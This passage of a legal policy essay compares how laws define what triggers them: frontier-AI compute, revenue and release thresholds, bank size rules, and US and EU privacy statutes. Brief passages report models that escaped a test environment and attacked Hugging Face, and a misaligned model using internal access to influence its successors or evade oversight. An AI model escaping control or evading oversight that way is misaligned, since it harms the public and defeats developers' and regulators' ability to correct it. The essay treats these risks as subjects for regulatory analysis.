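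The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, has the same gap, because a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test. The revenue threshold is an average of about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the states' figure, but a lab with no sales would still fall short. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test has no revenue condition and would cover that lab.

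The state laws can also be slow to cover a company that grows quickly. A developer that earns $100 million in 2027 and $5 billion in 2028 doesn't become "large" until January 2029, even if it releases its most dangerous model in early 2028. The federal bill would shorten the delay by recalculating its totals every month.

A trigger based on a developer's size could miss a firm that spends little, such as one that uses published methods to build a dangerous model for $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would cover too few developers if dangerous abilities spread to many such firms. They think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, because the newest risks would keep appearing there first. They have no "very good answer" for the other developers. They put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure than in strict controls on who may possess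 powerful models, because such controls would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

California's lawmakers chose to exempt small firms. The committee's analysis proposed a revenue test of $100 million to avoid burdening startups, and the final law set it at $500 million. The July version of the bill let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but not to include poorly funded developers or those well behind the frontier. If such developers turned out to be dangerous, the attorney general had to propose a solution to the legislature.

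### Affiliates

A company might also try to stay small on paper by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Courts can disregard a sham separation between companies, labor law can treat linked firms as one employer, and banking law looks at who controls whom. So few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to evade the law would probably be obvious.

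The state laws add up the revenue of all companies under common control, so a small lab owned by a large corporation counts as large. But if a cloud company financed a lab and supplied its chips without controlling it, the cloud company's revenue wouldn't count.

California's SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Suppose one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, but under the literal wording of SB 53, neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* deals with this better. Like the Illinois law, it defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so the two companies could count as one developer.

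The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out the simplest case, a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. State law covers that case because it counts companies that control one another "directly or indirectly". The federal omission is probably a drafting error, and Congress could fix it with a few words.

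### Large firms with little risky activity

Revenue alone doesn't bring a company under any of these laws. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no duties under them if it only uses other companies' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's law leaves out firms that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. The compute test excludes these companies from the laws, and the definition of covered research excludes them from Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal.

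Their proposal could still cover a company that spends $1.2 billion a year on a general-purpose model well behind the frontier. If the law required only periodic disclosure, the company could report at little cost that it had found nothing alarming. Requiring constant inspections or an operating license for such a company would be much harder to justify.

The federal bill's spending test is broader because it counts money spent on any kind of AI. A carmaker that had trained one frontier model would have to include its spending on self-driving software. The test also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer spending just under $1 billion could become "large" by testing its models more thoroughly. Congress could exclude that spending, much as Casper and colleagues would exclude safety work from compute totals.

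### The case for keeping compute

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI writing for themselves, compared the approaches in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the draft of the California frontier report. They prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They argue that the special risks of foundation models come from the models themselves, while the companies that make them vary considerably. They say a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and related to the risk, and they think compute meets these criteria best for now.

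Their reasons are largely those of Heim and Koessler, but they add that when two models use the same amount of inference compute, the one trained with more compute still tends to do better. To protect small companies, they would add exemptions or lighter duties rather than change the main threshold. The state laws now take roughly this approach, based on revenue.

They wrote in April 2025, before Anthropic disclosed that some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier. That disclosure weakens their claim about risk more than their claim about measurement. Revenue is easy to verify from audited accounts, but it depends on sales and may have little to do with what a company is building. Research spending is more closely related to the risk but harder to measure. Arnold and Bernardo admit that compute thresholds adapt poorly to technical change, and they call updating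 perhaps the most important element of an AI policy.

### The $50 billion and $250 billion bank thresholds

Bank supervision shows how a size threshold can fail even when everyone can measure size. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter supervision of bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. They had to meet tougher standards for capital and liquidity (cash and assets they could quickly sell), undergo stress tests and plan for their own failure. Medium-sized banks complained that the threshold caught firms too small to endanger the financial system. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion.

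Silicon Valley Bank was among those that had asked for a higher threshold. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, told a Senate committee in 2015 that banks like his did not pose systemic risks. The bank's parent company passed $50 billion in assets before the 2018 law, so the original threshold would have kept it under the stricter regime. It then grew from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021.

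The Federal Reserve did have stricter rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but it averaged assets over four quarters and gave growing banks time to adjust. Silicon Valley Bank's first mandatory stress test was therefore not due until 2024. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The government then guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading, although the bank had never reached $250 billion.

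The higher threshold was only part of the cause. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, estimated that under the pre-2019 rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. That shortfall might have forced it to act earlier. But the review also blamed supervisors, who had found many of the bank's problems and failed to make it fix them. An earlier stress test might not have helped, because the 2021 and 2022 scenarios assumed very low interest rates and the bank lost money when rates rose. The bank was in danger because it held long-term bonds and relied on a concentrated group of depositors who could leave together, and total assets don't measure either risk.

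AI companies can grow faster than banks, so averaging periods and calendar-year tests are likely to leave longer gaps in coverage relative to the pace of change. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If officials found that labs spending $400 million over three years were building dangerous models, they would need a new act of Congress to put those labs in the large tier. The states could not easily fill the gap, because the bill would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk.

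## Triggers keyed to a device, service or release channel

Between 1986 and 1991, Congress passed three privacy laws that apply only to certain types of service or machine. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) limits police access to messages, the Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA) protects records of what people watch, and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) restricts automated calls. Courts and regulators have since had to apply them to webmail, streaming and cloned voices. Similarly, many AI rules start to apply when a developer releases a model.

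### Email and the 180-day rule

ECPA's 1986 rules on stored messages have categories for two kinds of company. An "electronic communication service" lets users send or receive messages. At the time, a typical email user dialed in to a provider, downloaded any new messages and left no copies with the provider. A "remote computing service" offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network. Businesses that couldn't afford large computers used outside companies to process their payroll and other records.

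The category determined how easily the police could read a message. If a communication service had held the message in "electronic storage" for 180 days or less, the police needed a warrant, which requires probable cause. If the message was older, or a remote computing service held it, they could use a subpoena or a court order with a lower standard of proof. In those cases they had to notify the user but could often delay the notice. The House committee behind the rule reasoned that a message left with a provider for more than six months was more like a business record held by someone else.

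That reasoning stopped making sense when storage became cheap. Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a free gigabyte of space, and people began to keep their old email. An email that arrived in January had full protection in May and much less in August, though the email itself hadn't changed. The Justice Department also argued that a message was no longer in electronic storage once the user had opened it, so the police didn't need a warrant to get opened mail even if it was only a week old. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that view in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), but some other courts did not follow it.

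In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), fraud investigators asked Steven Warshak's internet provider to keep copies of his future emails, then used a subpoena and a court order to obtain about 27,000 of them. He found out about a year later. The Sixth Circuit compared email providers to post offices and telephone companies, which handle private messages without making them public. It held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of email, whatever its age, and that ECPA is unconstitutional to the extent that it allows the government to obtain them without one. The prosecution could still use Warshak's emails because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith.

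Large email providers then began to demand warrants nationwide. In 2013 a Justice Department official told a House subcommittee that there was no principled basis for treating email differently after 180 days. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to repeal the 180-day rule, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

Courts could easily apply ECPA's 180-day threshold, but it no longer covered most of the messages it was meant to protect, and Congress did not fix it. The fix came from the Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, which protects people's "papers" and doesn't mention any type of service. This is some evidence for triggers based on people, but not strong evidence, because the Fourth Amendment is also worded far more broadly than ECPA.

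A company that runs a chatbot may be a remote computing service under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), because the chatbot processes what users type. But ECPA protects the contents of their conversations only if the company holds them solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to read them for other purposes. If the company's terms let it use conversations to target advertising, those conversations may not be protected, so users of two very similar chatbots could have different rights.

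### Video tapes and web tracking

The VPPA grew out of a 1987 newspaper story about the movies rented by Judge Robert Bork, then a Supreme Court nominee. A video store clerk had given a reporter a list of 146 of them, according to *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look* (Kunzelman, 2026). Congress passed the law a year later.

The U.S. Code section *Wrongful disclosure of video tape rental or sale records* makes a "video tape service provider" liable if it knowingly discloses "personally identifiable information" about a "consumer". A provider is anyone whose business is renting out, selling or delivering "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". A court can award each person at least $2,500, so a class action for a million viewers could seek $2.5 billion.

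Viewers sued the streaming service Hulu in 2011, alleging that it had sent their viewing choices to advertising and analytics companies, in some cases with their Facebook IDs. Hulu argued that "materials" in the law meant physical objects, so the law covered shops and not websites. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the Northern District of California disagreed in *In re Hulu Privacy Litigation* (2012). She read the wording as referring to video content, however it is delivered, and noted that the Senate's report on the bill mentioned laser discs and other formats besides tape.

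The law professor William McGeveran told reporters that Congress had clearly wanted a technology-neutral reading, according to IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals. Balasubramani, in *Court Declines to Dismiss Video Privacy Protection Act Claims against Hulu*, thought the court could probably have ruled either way. Hulu would have had a much easier case if the statute had not included the words "or similar audio visual materials".

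Most of the recent lawsuits are about tracking pixels, pieces of code that report a website visitor's activity to another company. Facebook's pixel can send the name and web address of a video together with the viewer's Facebook ID. WilmerHale's *2025 Year In Review* (2026) describes the problems these cases have exposed in three of the law's four definitions.

Two appeals courts held in 2025 that movie theaters are not video tape service providers, partly because the audience can't pause, rewind or rewatch the film. A person's choice of film can therefore be protected at home but not at a theater, although it reveals the same thing about them. A company whose main business isn't video, such as LinkedIn, may count as a provider if it regularly delivers videos to users and makes some money from it.

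Courts also disagree about what counts as identifying someone. The First Circuit asks whether the company could reasonably foresee that the information would reveal who watched what. The Second, Third and Ninth Circuits ask whether an ordinary person could tell who watched what from the information. In *Solomon v. Flipps Media* (2025), the Second Circuit found that an ordinary person couldn't, because the video title and the viewer's social media ID were embedded in lines of code. But the company receiving the data reads it with software, so the format is hardly an obstacle. The ordinary-person test can therefore leave a disclosure outside the law simply because it is in the format websites normally use.

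The Supreme Court is now considering who counts as a "consumer" under the Video Privacy Protection Act, which defines the term as a "renter, purchaser, or subscriber of goods or services" from a video tape service provider. Michael Salazar signed up for an email newsletter from 247Sports, a college sports site owned by Paramount, and watched videos on the site while logged into Facebook. He says Paramount reported his viewing to Facebook without his consent, and he argues that he is a consumer because the newsletter is one of Paramount's services.

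The Sixth Circuit rejected this by two votes to one in *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2025). The majority read "goods or services" in light of the definition of the provider and concluded that a consumer must subscribe to something audiovisual. It added that, according to the Senate report, a department store selling videos would have to protect only its video transactions. Judge Rachel Bloomekatz dissented, objecting that the majority had inserted the word "audiovisual" into the definition. She pointed out that disclosing Bork's rentals would have been just as invasive if he had rented from a supermarket with a video department.

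The Second and Seventh Circuits had already taken the broader view. In their reading, the limit comes from the definition of personally identifiable information, which refers to videos a person has requested or obtained. The D.C. Circuit's view is even narrower than the Sixth's and protects people only for the videos they bought, rented or subscribed to.

Suppose a supermarket also runs a video site that qualifies it as a provider. A shopper buys bread and later watches a free cooking video on the site. Under the broad reading, buying the bread makes the shopper a consumer, so the store may disclose the bread purchase but not which video the shopper watched. Under the Sixth Circuit's reading, it may disclose both. A visitor who watches the same video without buying anything or signing up is probably unprotected under either reading. The definition of "consumer" depends on a commercial relationship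 with a particular type of business, although the word suggests a trigger based on the affected person.

On January 26, 2026, the justices agreed to hear the case, and they heard argument on October 14. The docket (*Michael Salazar, Petitioner v. Paramount Global, dba 247Sports*, 2025) showed no decision as of November 20. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought the Court would probably side with Salazar, perhaps with limits. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* emphasized several justices' worry about a flood of lawsuits. Kunzelman reports that Justice Elena Kagan called the wording "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer that companies could simply get consent or stop selling the information. Justice Samuel Alito asked why so many lower-court judges had rejected such a literal reading.

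The question before the Supreme Court in *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026) concerns only which goods and services make someone a consumer. Even if Salazar won, most pixel cases in the Second Circuit would still fail because of the ordinary-person test.

### Autodialers and artificial voices

Two of the TCPA's triggers make a better comparison because they appear in the same sentence and serve the same purpose. The law bars callers from using either an "automatic telephone dialing system" or an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to call a cell phone without the recipient's consent, except in emergencies.

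The Act defines an automatic dialing system, or autodialer, as equipment that can store or produce the numbers to call "using a random or sequential number generator", and then dial them. In 1991 some telemarketers used machines that made up numbers at random or by counting upward, which could ring emergency lines or tie up every line at a business whose numbers ran in sequence. Callers later found it more useful to call stored lists of real people's numbers.

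The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to keep the definition current. In 2003 it decided that autodialers included predictive dialers, which usually call numbers from a list and time the calls for when an agent is likely to be free. In 2015 it interpreted the equipment's "capacity" so broadly that the definition seemed to cover ordinary smartphones. The D.C. Circuit struck down that interpretation in 2018.

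Noah Duguid sued Facebook because it kept texting him about attempts to log in to an account he had never created. Facebook's system sent the texts automatically, but to numbers stored in a database. All nine Supreme Court justices ruled for the company in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). Duguid argued that the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" grammatically applied only to producing numbers, so a machine that merely stores and dials them would count. The Court decided that the phrase applied to storing as well.

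Duguid warned that number generators were a "senescent technology" and that this reading would soon make the definition useless. Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, also calls the generators obsolescent. The Court answered Duguid that it "cannot rewrite the TCPA to update it for modern technology". Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Duguid's quarrel was with Congress, which had not defined an autodialer "as malleably as he would have liked" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2021).

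The justices had good reason to be cautious, since they had to choose between a reading that covered almost no modern marketing equipment and Duguid's, which would have covered virtually every modern cell phone. Courthouse News reports that Sotomayor compared Duguid's reading to taking a chainsaw to the problem. Some plaintiffs then argued that a dialer qualifies if it uses random numbers to decide the order in which it calls people on a list. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), holding that the dialer must generate the telephone numbers themselves.

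The other phrase, "artificial or prerecorded voice," was much easier to apply to new technology. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The next month the FCC ruled unanimously that the phrase includes AI-generated voices. The ruling took effect immediately and required no action from Congress.

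The New Hampshire calls played a recording, so the word "prerecorded" would probably have covered them anyway. "Artificial" matters more for an AI agent that generates its replies during a live conversation. Telemarketers could not buy such an agent in 1991.

This phrase lasted better because it describes what the person answering the phone hears. The definition of an autodialer depends on a component that the recipient never notices and the caller can replace cheaply. A caller can also replace the software that produces a synthetic voice, but the voice will still be artificial unless the caller hires people to talk. Both triggers are about technology, so the wording explains why one lasted better. A drafter who wants a technical trigger to last should probably describe the part of the technology that reaches the affected person, rather than the mechanism behind it.

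The voice trigger can apply to someone who has lost the ability to speak and makes calls with a synthetic voice, and in August 2024 the FCC proposed an exemption for people with disabilities. The trigger also doesn't cover anything that isn't a voice. After *Duguid*, an AI system could write a different text message to every person on a stored list without setting off either trigger, although other rules, such as those on the national Do Not Call Registry, might still apply.

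The FCC's ruling also carries less weight than it did in 2024. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges hearing private lawsuits under the TCPA don't have to follow the agency's interpretation. Most judges would probably still agree that an AI voice is "artificial" in the ordinary sense of the word, whereas the FCC's broad interpretation of autodialers had no such support in the text.

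### The debate over technology-neutral law

These cases seem to be a reason to draft laws without referring to particular technologies. Legal scholars have argued about that advice for decades, partly because people mean different things by it.

*Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Bert-Jaap Koops, 2006) distinguishes several aims of technology neutrality. A legislature may want to regulate the effects of conduct rather than the means, treat online activity like its offline equivalent, avoid favoring one technology over another, or keep a statute from going out of date. A law can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. The Video Privacy Protection Act, as the Hulu court read it, treats streaming like tape rental and has adapted to new formats, but it still treats a streamed film differently from the same film in a theater. Koops also saw a trade-off between keeping a law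 durable and making its requirements clear.

Chris Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, distinguished degrees of neutrality. Some laws, like the law of murder, apply regardless of technology. Others apply to one kind of technology however it is built, which is roughly how the FCC treats artificial voices. The autodialer definition isn't neutral even in this limited sense, because it covers one way of choosing whom to call and leaves out another. Reed thought neutrality was sometimes impossible and sometimes not worth having.

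Bennett Moses argues, as mentioned in the first section, that neutral drafting can't replace the institutions that apply a law to new facts. The TCPA is evidence for this, because callers were in some doubt about what even "artificial or prerecorded voice" covered until the FCC issued a ruling.

Brad Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) makes a stronger criticism, using copyright law. Congress wrote the Copyright Act of 1976 to cover methods "now known or later developed". Greenberg argues that such broad wording often defeats its own purpose, because courts must apply it to technologies whose costs and benefits the legislature never considered. *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) shows the difficulty. Aereo assigned each subscriber a tiny antenna and sent them broadcast television over the internet. The Supreme Court split six to three on whether this was a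 "public performance". The majority relied on Aereo's resemblance to the cable companies Congress had in mind in 1976, and had to reassure other businesses that it was not ruling on cloud storage.

In *The Argument against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*, Paul Ohm (2010) defended surveillance laws that name a specific technology. As people switch to other technologies, such a law covers less of what they do, and the government has to ask for new powers. Legislators can then consider the new technology when they debate those powers. A neutral law automatically extends the old powers to new technologies. For example, the rules on pen registers, devices that record the numbers someone dials, once referred to equipment attached to a telephone line. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 replaced this with broader language that also covers internet addressing. In Ohm's view, such changes let police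 powers grow with technology without anyone deciding that they should.

His argument depends on someone with influence wanting the legislature to revisit the law. The police and the Justice Department have every reason to ask for a new surveillance power when an old one goes out of date, but people may not notice when they lose a protection that way. In November 2012 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would have required a warrant for all stored email. The bill also included a change Netflix wanted, which let people consent online to sharing their video history for up to two years at a time. Congress passed the video change and dropped the warrant requirement.

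AI safety laws mostly protect an unorganized public from organized companies, so a specific trigger that goes out of date will tend to help developers, who can wait. Ohm's argument works better if the statute makes legislative inaction bad for developers, for instance by imposing stricter default duties on them if the legislature hasn't revised a threshold by a set date. Under SB 53, the old threshold stays in force if the legislature doesn't act.

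### AI rules that begin at release

The EU's AI Act takes much of its structure from European product safety law, which covers goods such as toys and elevators. That law applies mainly when a manufacturer places a product on the market, because before then the product can usually hurt only the people who make it. The AI Act likewise applies to general-purpose models when a provider places them on the EU market, which means first supplying them for distribution or use there in the course of business, whether for payment or free. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point.

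The rules can also depend on how a developer releases a model. A company that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source license, along with information on the model's design and use, is exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

Unlike toys, AI models can have effects outside the company before anyone sells them. The models that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had escaped from a test environment. Thieves can steal a model's weights as easily before its release as after. A company can also use a finished model for its own coding and research without releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that such internal use could let a company automate AI research out of public view, and that a misaligned model might use its access to the company's systems to gain influence over its successors.

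Legislators have dealt with this gap in different ways.

| Law or bill | Model that only its developer uses |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer could not use it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, except to train or evaluate it or to comply with the law |
| SB 53 | Large developers must cover internal use in their safety frameworks and send the state summaries of the risks |
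| EU AI Act | No duties for the model, unless the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights |

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a model when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. Access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. A company that gives a new model to 50 outside firms to use in their business has deployed it, but giving the same firms access mainly for testing is not deployment. A company that uses a model only internally never has to publish the report.

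Other parts of SB 53 apply directly to internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review those assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It sends summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

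Models can improve a lot in the three months between summaries. If the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for work a computer can check, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8 in that time. The duties also don't cover the efficient models and the well-funded labs without sales discussed in earlier sections.

The European position is more complicated because the Act's duties can apply before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main pre-training run. Companies can sign the accompanying Code of Practice to show that they comply, and those that sign commit to assessing systemic risks throughout the model's life. A model that ends up on the European market should therefore have had some safety work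 done on it during training.

This works less well for a model that never reaches the market. Recital 97 says that a provider's duties should not apply to its own model if it uses the model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company might use a model only to design and train its next commercial model. One could argue that this work is essential to the later product. The company could reply that its engineers would have built the product anyway, only more slowly. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, so either position would be arguable.

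The exemption could also reward the wrong decision. If a developer finds during testing that a model is too dangerous to sell and uses it only for its own research, customers are protected, but the model may fall outside the European rules even though the developer knows it is dangerous. Under SB 53, the developer would still have to address the model in its framework and its summaries to the state.

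A better trigger would be the first use of a model for anything other than testing, whoever the user is. SB 1047 took this approach. As with "artificial voice", moving the model from one channel to another doesn't change whether the law applies. But it is hard to decide where testing ends. A developer that evaluates a model on real research problems and keeps the solutions is both testing the model and using it. SB 53's phrase "extensively internally" leaves that judgment largely to the developer. The periodic company-wide reports that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would avoid much of this problem, because they would be due on fixed dates whether or not the developer thought it had started using the model.

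## Privacy law triggered by whose data is used

The European Union's old data protection law applied to foreign companies based on where their equipment was. The law that replaced it, adopted in 2016, applies to them based on where the affected people are. The law's purpose and many of its duties stayed the same, so the change is an unusually good test of the two triggers. Two American laws, on children's data and patients' data, show the effects of protecting particular people but regulating only certain companies.

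European law covers "personal data", meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Most duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data.

### From equipment to people

The Data Protection Directive of 1995 covered companies that processed data in connection with an office or other establishment in a member state. It covered a company with no such establishment only if the company used equipment, "automated or otherwise", in a member state for more than passing data through. According to the Article 29 Working Party's *Working document on determining the international application of EU data protection law* (2002), a paper by Europe's national privacy regulators, legislators worried that companies might move abroad to escape the law. They chose the location of equipment as the test because international law had long relied on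 such physical links.

Then websites began to use cookies, small text files that a site stores on a visitor's computer and reads back on later visits. The Article 29 Working Party decided that the visitor's computer was equipment and that a site made use of it by setting a cookie. An American shop with no European office could therefore come under French law because of a cookie on a laptop in Lyon. The same reasoning covered spyware and JavaScript that collected personal data. To avoid covering every visit to a foreign site, the Working Party added that the site had to intend to process personal data and have some control over how the equipment worked.

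This reading protected many people, but only because of how the websites worked. If two foreign sites built the same profile of the same visitor, one with cookies and the other from records on its own servers, only the first would clearly be using equipment in Europe.

Cloud computing caused the opposite problem. A Brazilian clinic might store its Brazilian patients' records with an American company that rents servers in Dublin. In *Data Protection Jurisdiction and Cloud Computing*, Hon, Hörnle and Millard (2011) show that such a customer could come under European law, even if it didn't know where the servers were. It might then need a legal justification for sending the records back to Brazil. They warn that this uncertainty could discourage foreign companies from using European data centers.

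In December 2010 the regulators published Opinion 8/2010. The accompanying press release, the Article 29 Working Party's *European Data Protection Authorities clarify rules on applicable law* (2010), acknowledges that the Directive's rule is "not very easy to understand and implement". Most other language versions of the Directive used a word closer to "means" than to "equipment", and the regulators adopted that broader sense, which could include even questionnaires. Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Opinion on the Applicability of European*, a law firm's summary, reports that the regulators recognized this reading might apply European law to nearly everyone. They suggested asking instead whether a company targeted people in Europe, and keeping the equipment test only as a fallback with a few basic duties.

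The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, largely followed the first suggestion. Article 3(2) covers a company outside the EU that processes the data of people "who are in the Union" if the processing relates to offering them goods or services, free or paid, or to monitoring their behavior there. The European Commission's 2012 draft covered people "residing" in the Union. The final wording also covers visitors, and citizenship and residence make no difference, according to the legal blog Privacy World.

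A person's presence in Europe isn't enough by itself to trigger the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, gives the example of an American tourist in Europe who uses a news app aimed only at the US market. The GDPR doesn't cover that app, but it does cover an American startup that offers tourists a map of Paris and Rome.

The Brazilian clinic is now outside the GDPR, although the company running the Dublin servers still has some duties. It also no longer matters whether a site tracks visitors with cookies or a newer method. In March 2023, the Italian regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, although OpenAI had no establishment in the EU and the GDPR was not written with chatbots in mind. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks and made changes before bringing it back.

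The monitoring test can also protect people who have never dealt with the company. Clearview AI, an American firm, collected billions of photographs from the web and sold police forces a tool for identifying faces. Regulators in France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022. Collecting fines from a company with no office in Europe has been much harder than imposing them, a problem the Directive also had.

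Article 3(2) may still not cover some uses of Europeans' data. If a foreign lab copies a large part of the web once, trains a model on it and sells nothing in Europe, it isn't offering Europeans anything, and copying their data once isn't obviously monitoring them.

The GDPR's trigger has worked better than the Directive's, which depended on the location of equipment, because where a machine was had less and less to do with whose privacy was at stake. The two triggers were similarly broad, since "equipment, automated or otherwise" is about as general a phrase as "people in the Union", and regulators interpreted it as broadly as they could. This makes the comparison better evidence for affected-party triggers than the history of the US email law in the previous section, where the constitutional rule that replaced the statute was also much broader. The GDPR's trigger has been tested for only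 eight years, though, and its drafters had seen the Directive's mistakes.

### Children and the advantage of not knowing

The European regulators compared their targeting idea to COPPA, the American children's privacy law. COPPA applies only to online services that are directed to children under 13 or have "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13.

The Act lists kinds of personal information, such as names and email addresses, and lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) add other identifiers that make it possible to contact a specific person. In 2013 the FTC added precise location, photographs and recordings of children, and cookies and similar identifiers that follow a user over time. It also made advertising networks responsible if they knew they were collecting data through a children's site.

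The latest changes took longer, with a review that began in 2019, when the FTC asked about educational software and voice-controlled devices (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The agency published the amended *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (Federal Trade Commission, 2025) in April 2025, and operators have until April 22, 2026 to comply (Hunton, *FTC Publishes Final COPPA Rule Amendments*, 2025). The new rule covers biometric identifiers such as voiceprints. The FTC also said that an operator needs separate parental consent to disclose children's data to another company for training AI.

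According to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025), the 2025 rule also has new standards for "mixed audience" services, which are directed to children but not mainly to them. These services can ask users' ages before collecting anything else and apply the children's rules only to those who say they are under 13. To decide whether a service is directed to children at all, the FTC can look at its marketing plans, user reviews and the ages of people who use similar services.

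The FTC can't change the knowledge standard, because Congress wrote it into the Act. Suppose a general-audience video app has 10 million users, of whom 8% are under 13. If it asks for birth dates and the children answer honestly, it needs parental consent to keep the data of 800,000 users. If it never asks, it may have no duties to any of them, even if its own statistics show that 8% of its users are children, because it doesn't know which ones.

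In a 2019 complaint, the FTC and New York's attorney general alleged that YouTube told toy companies how popular it was with children while telling an advertising company that it had no users under 13. Google, which owns YouTube, paid $170 million to settle. The case depended on YouTube knowing that particular channels were for children, so it would have been much harder to bring against a site without sections so clearly meant for them.

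If a child tells a chatbot that she is in fourth grade, the software processes her message and may adjust its answer to suit her, but no employee reads the message. The Act doesn't define "actual knowledge" in a way that settles whether the company now has it.

In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill that would have added knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". A court could then have considered evidence that a company had but chose to ignore. The House never voted on that bill, but in June 2026 it passed its own package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. The package leaves out a duty of care that senators consider essential, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation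 Clears Panel* reports that several senators have called the House package "toothless".

The best argument for keeping the "actual knowledge" standard is that a looser one would push cautious companies to check everyone's age, so they would collect more data about adults in order to protect children. California has tried to limit this extra data collection. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025, requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device and to pass an age range to apps. Every app gets the same age range without asking for a birth date, and the law treats developers that receive it as having actual knowledge of it. A parent can still defeat the system by entering a false age.

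### Patients outside the health system

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 led to the main American rules on medical privacy. The rules protect patients but bind only health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, health care providers that send certain transactions electronically, and contractors that handle data for any of these. A therapist who takes only cash and never bills electronically can be outside HIPAA.

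This list covered most organizations that held medical records in the 1990s, but it doesn't cover most health apps. HIPAA protects a patient's blood test result when a hospital holds it. If the patient has the hospital send the result to an app of her choice, or pastes it into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally doesn't protect that copy, even though the information is the same and the copy in the app may be easier to sell.

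Congress dealt with a small part of this gap in 2009. It told the FTC to require companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records to notify people after a breach. The FTC issued the rule that year but didn't enforce it until 2023, when it brought a case against GoodRx, a prescription discount service. GoodRx had told Facebook, Google and others about its users' medications and health conditions. Although no hacker was involved, the FTC treated this as a breach because the users hadn't authorized it. GoodRx paid $1.5 million. In 2024 the agency rewrote the rule to make clear that it covers health apps and such unauthorized sharing.

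The FTC did well with the law it had, but a duty to report breaches is a poor substitute for a privacy law because it doesn't give patients most of the rights they have under HIPAA. Washington State went further in 2023 with its My Health My Data Act. The act is triggered by a consumer's health data, including conditions that a company infers from other data, whether or not the company is in the health business. It exempts information that HIPAA already protects, so it applies mainly to companies that HIPAA's list leaves out.

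### When data relates to an identifiable person

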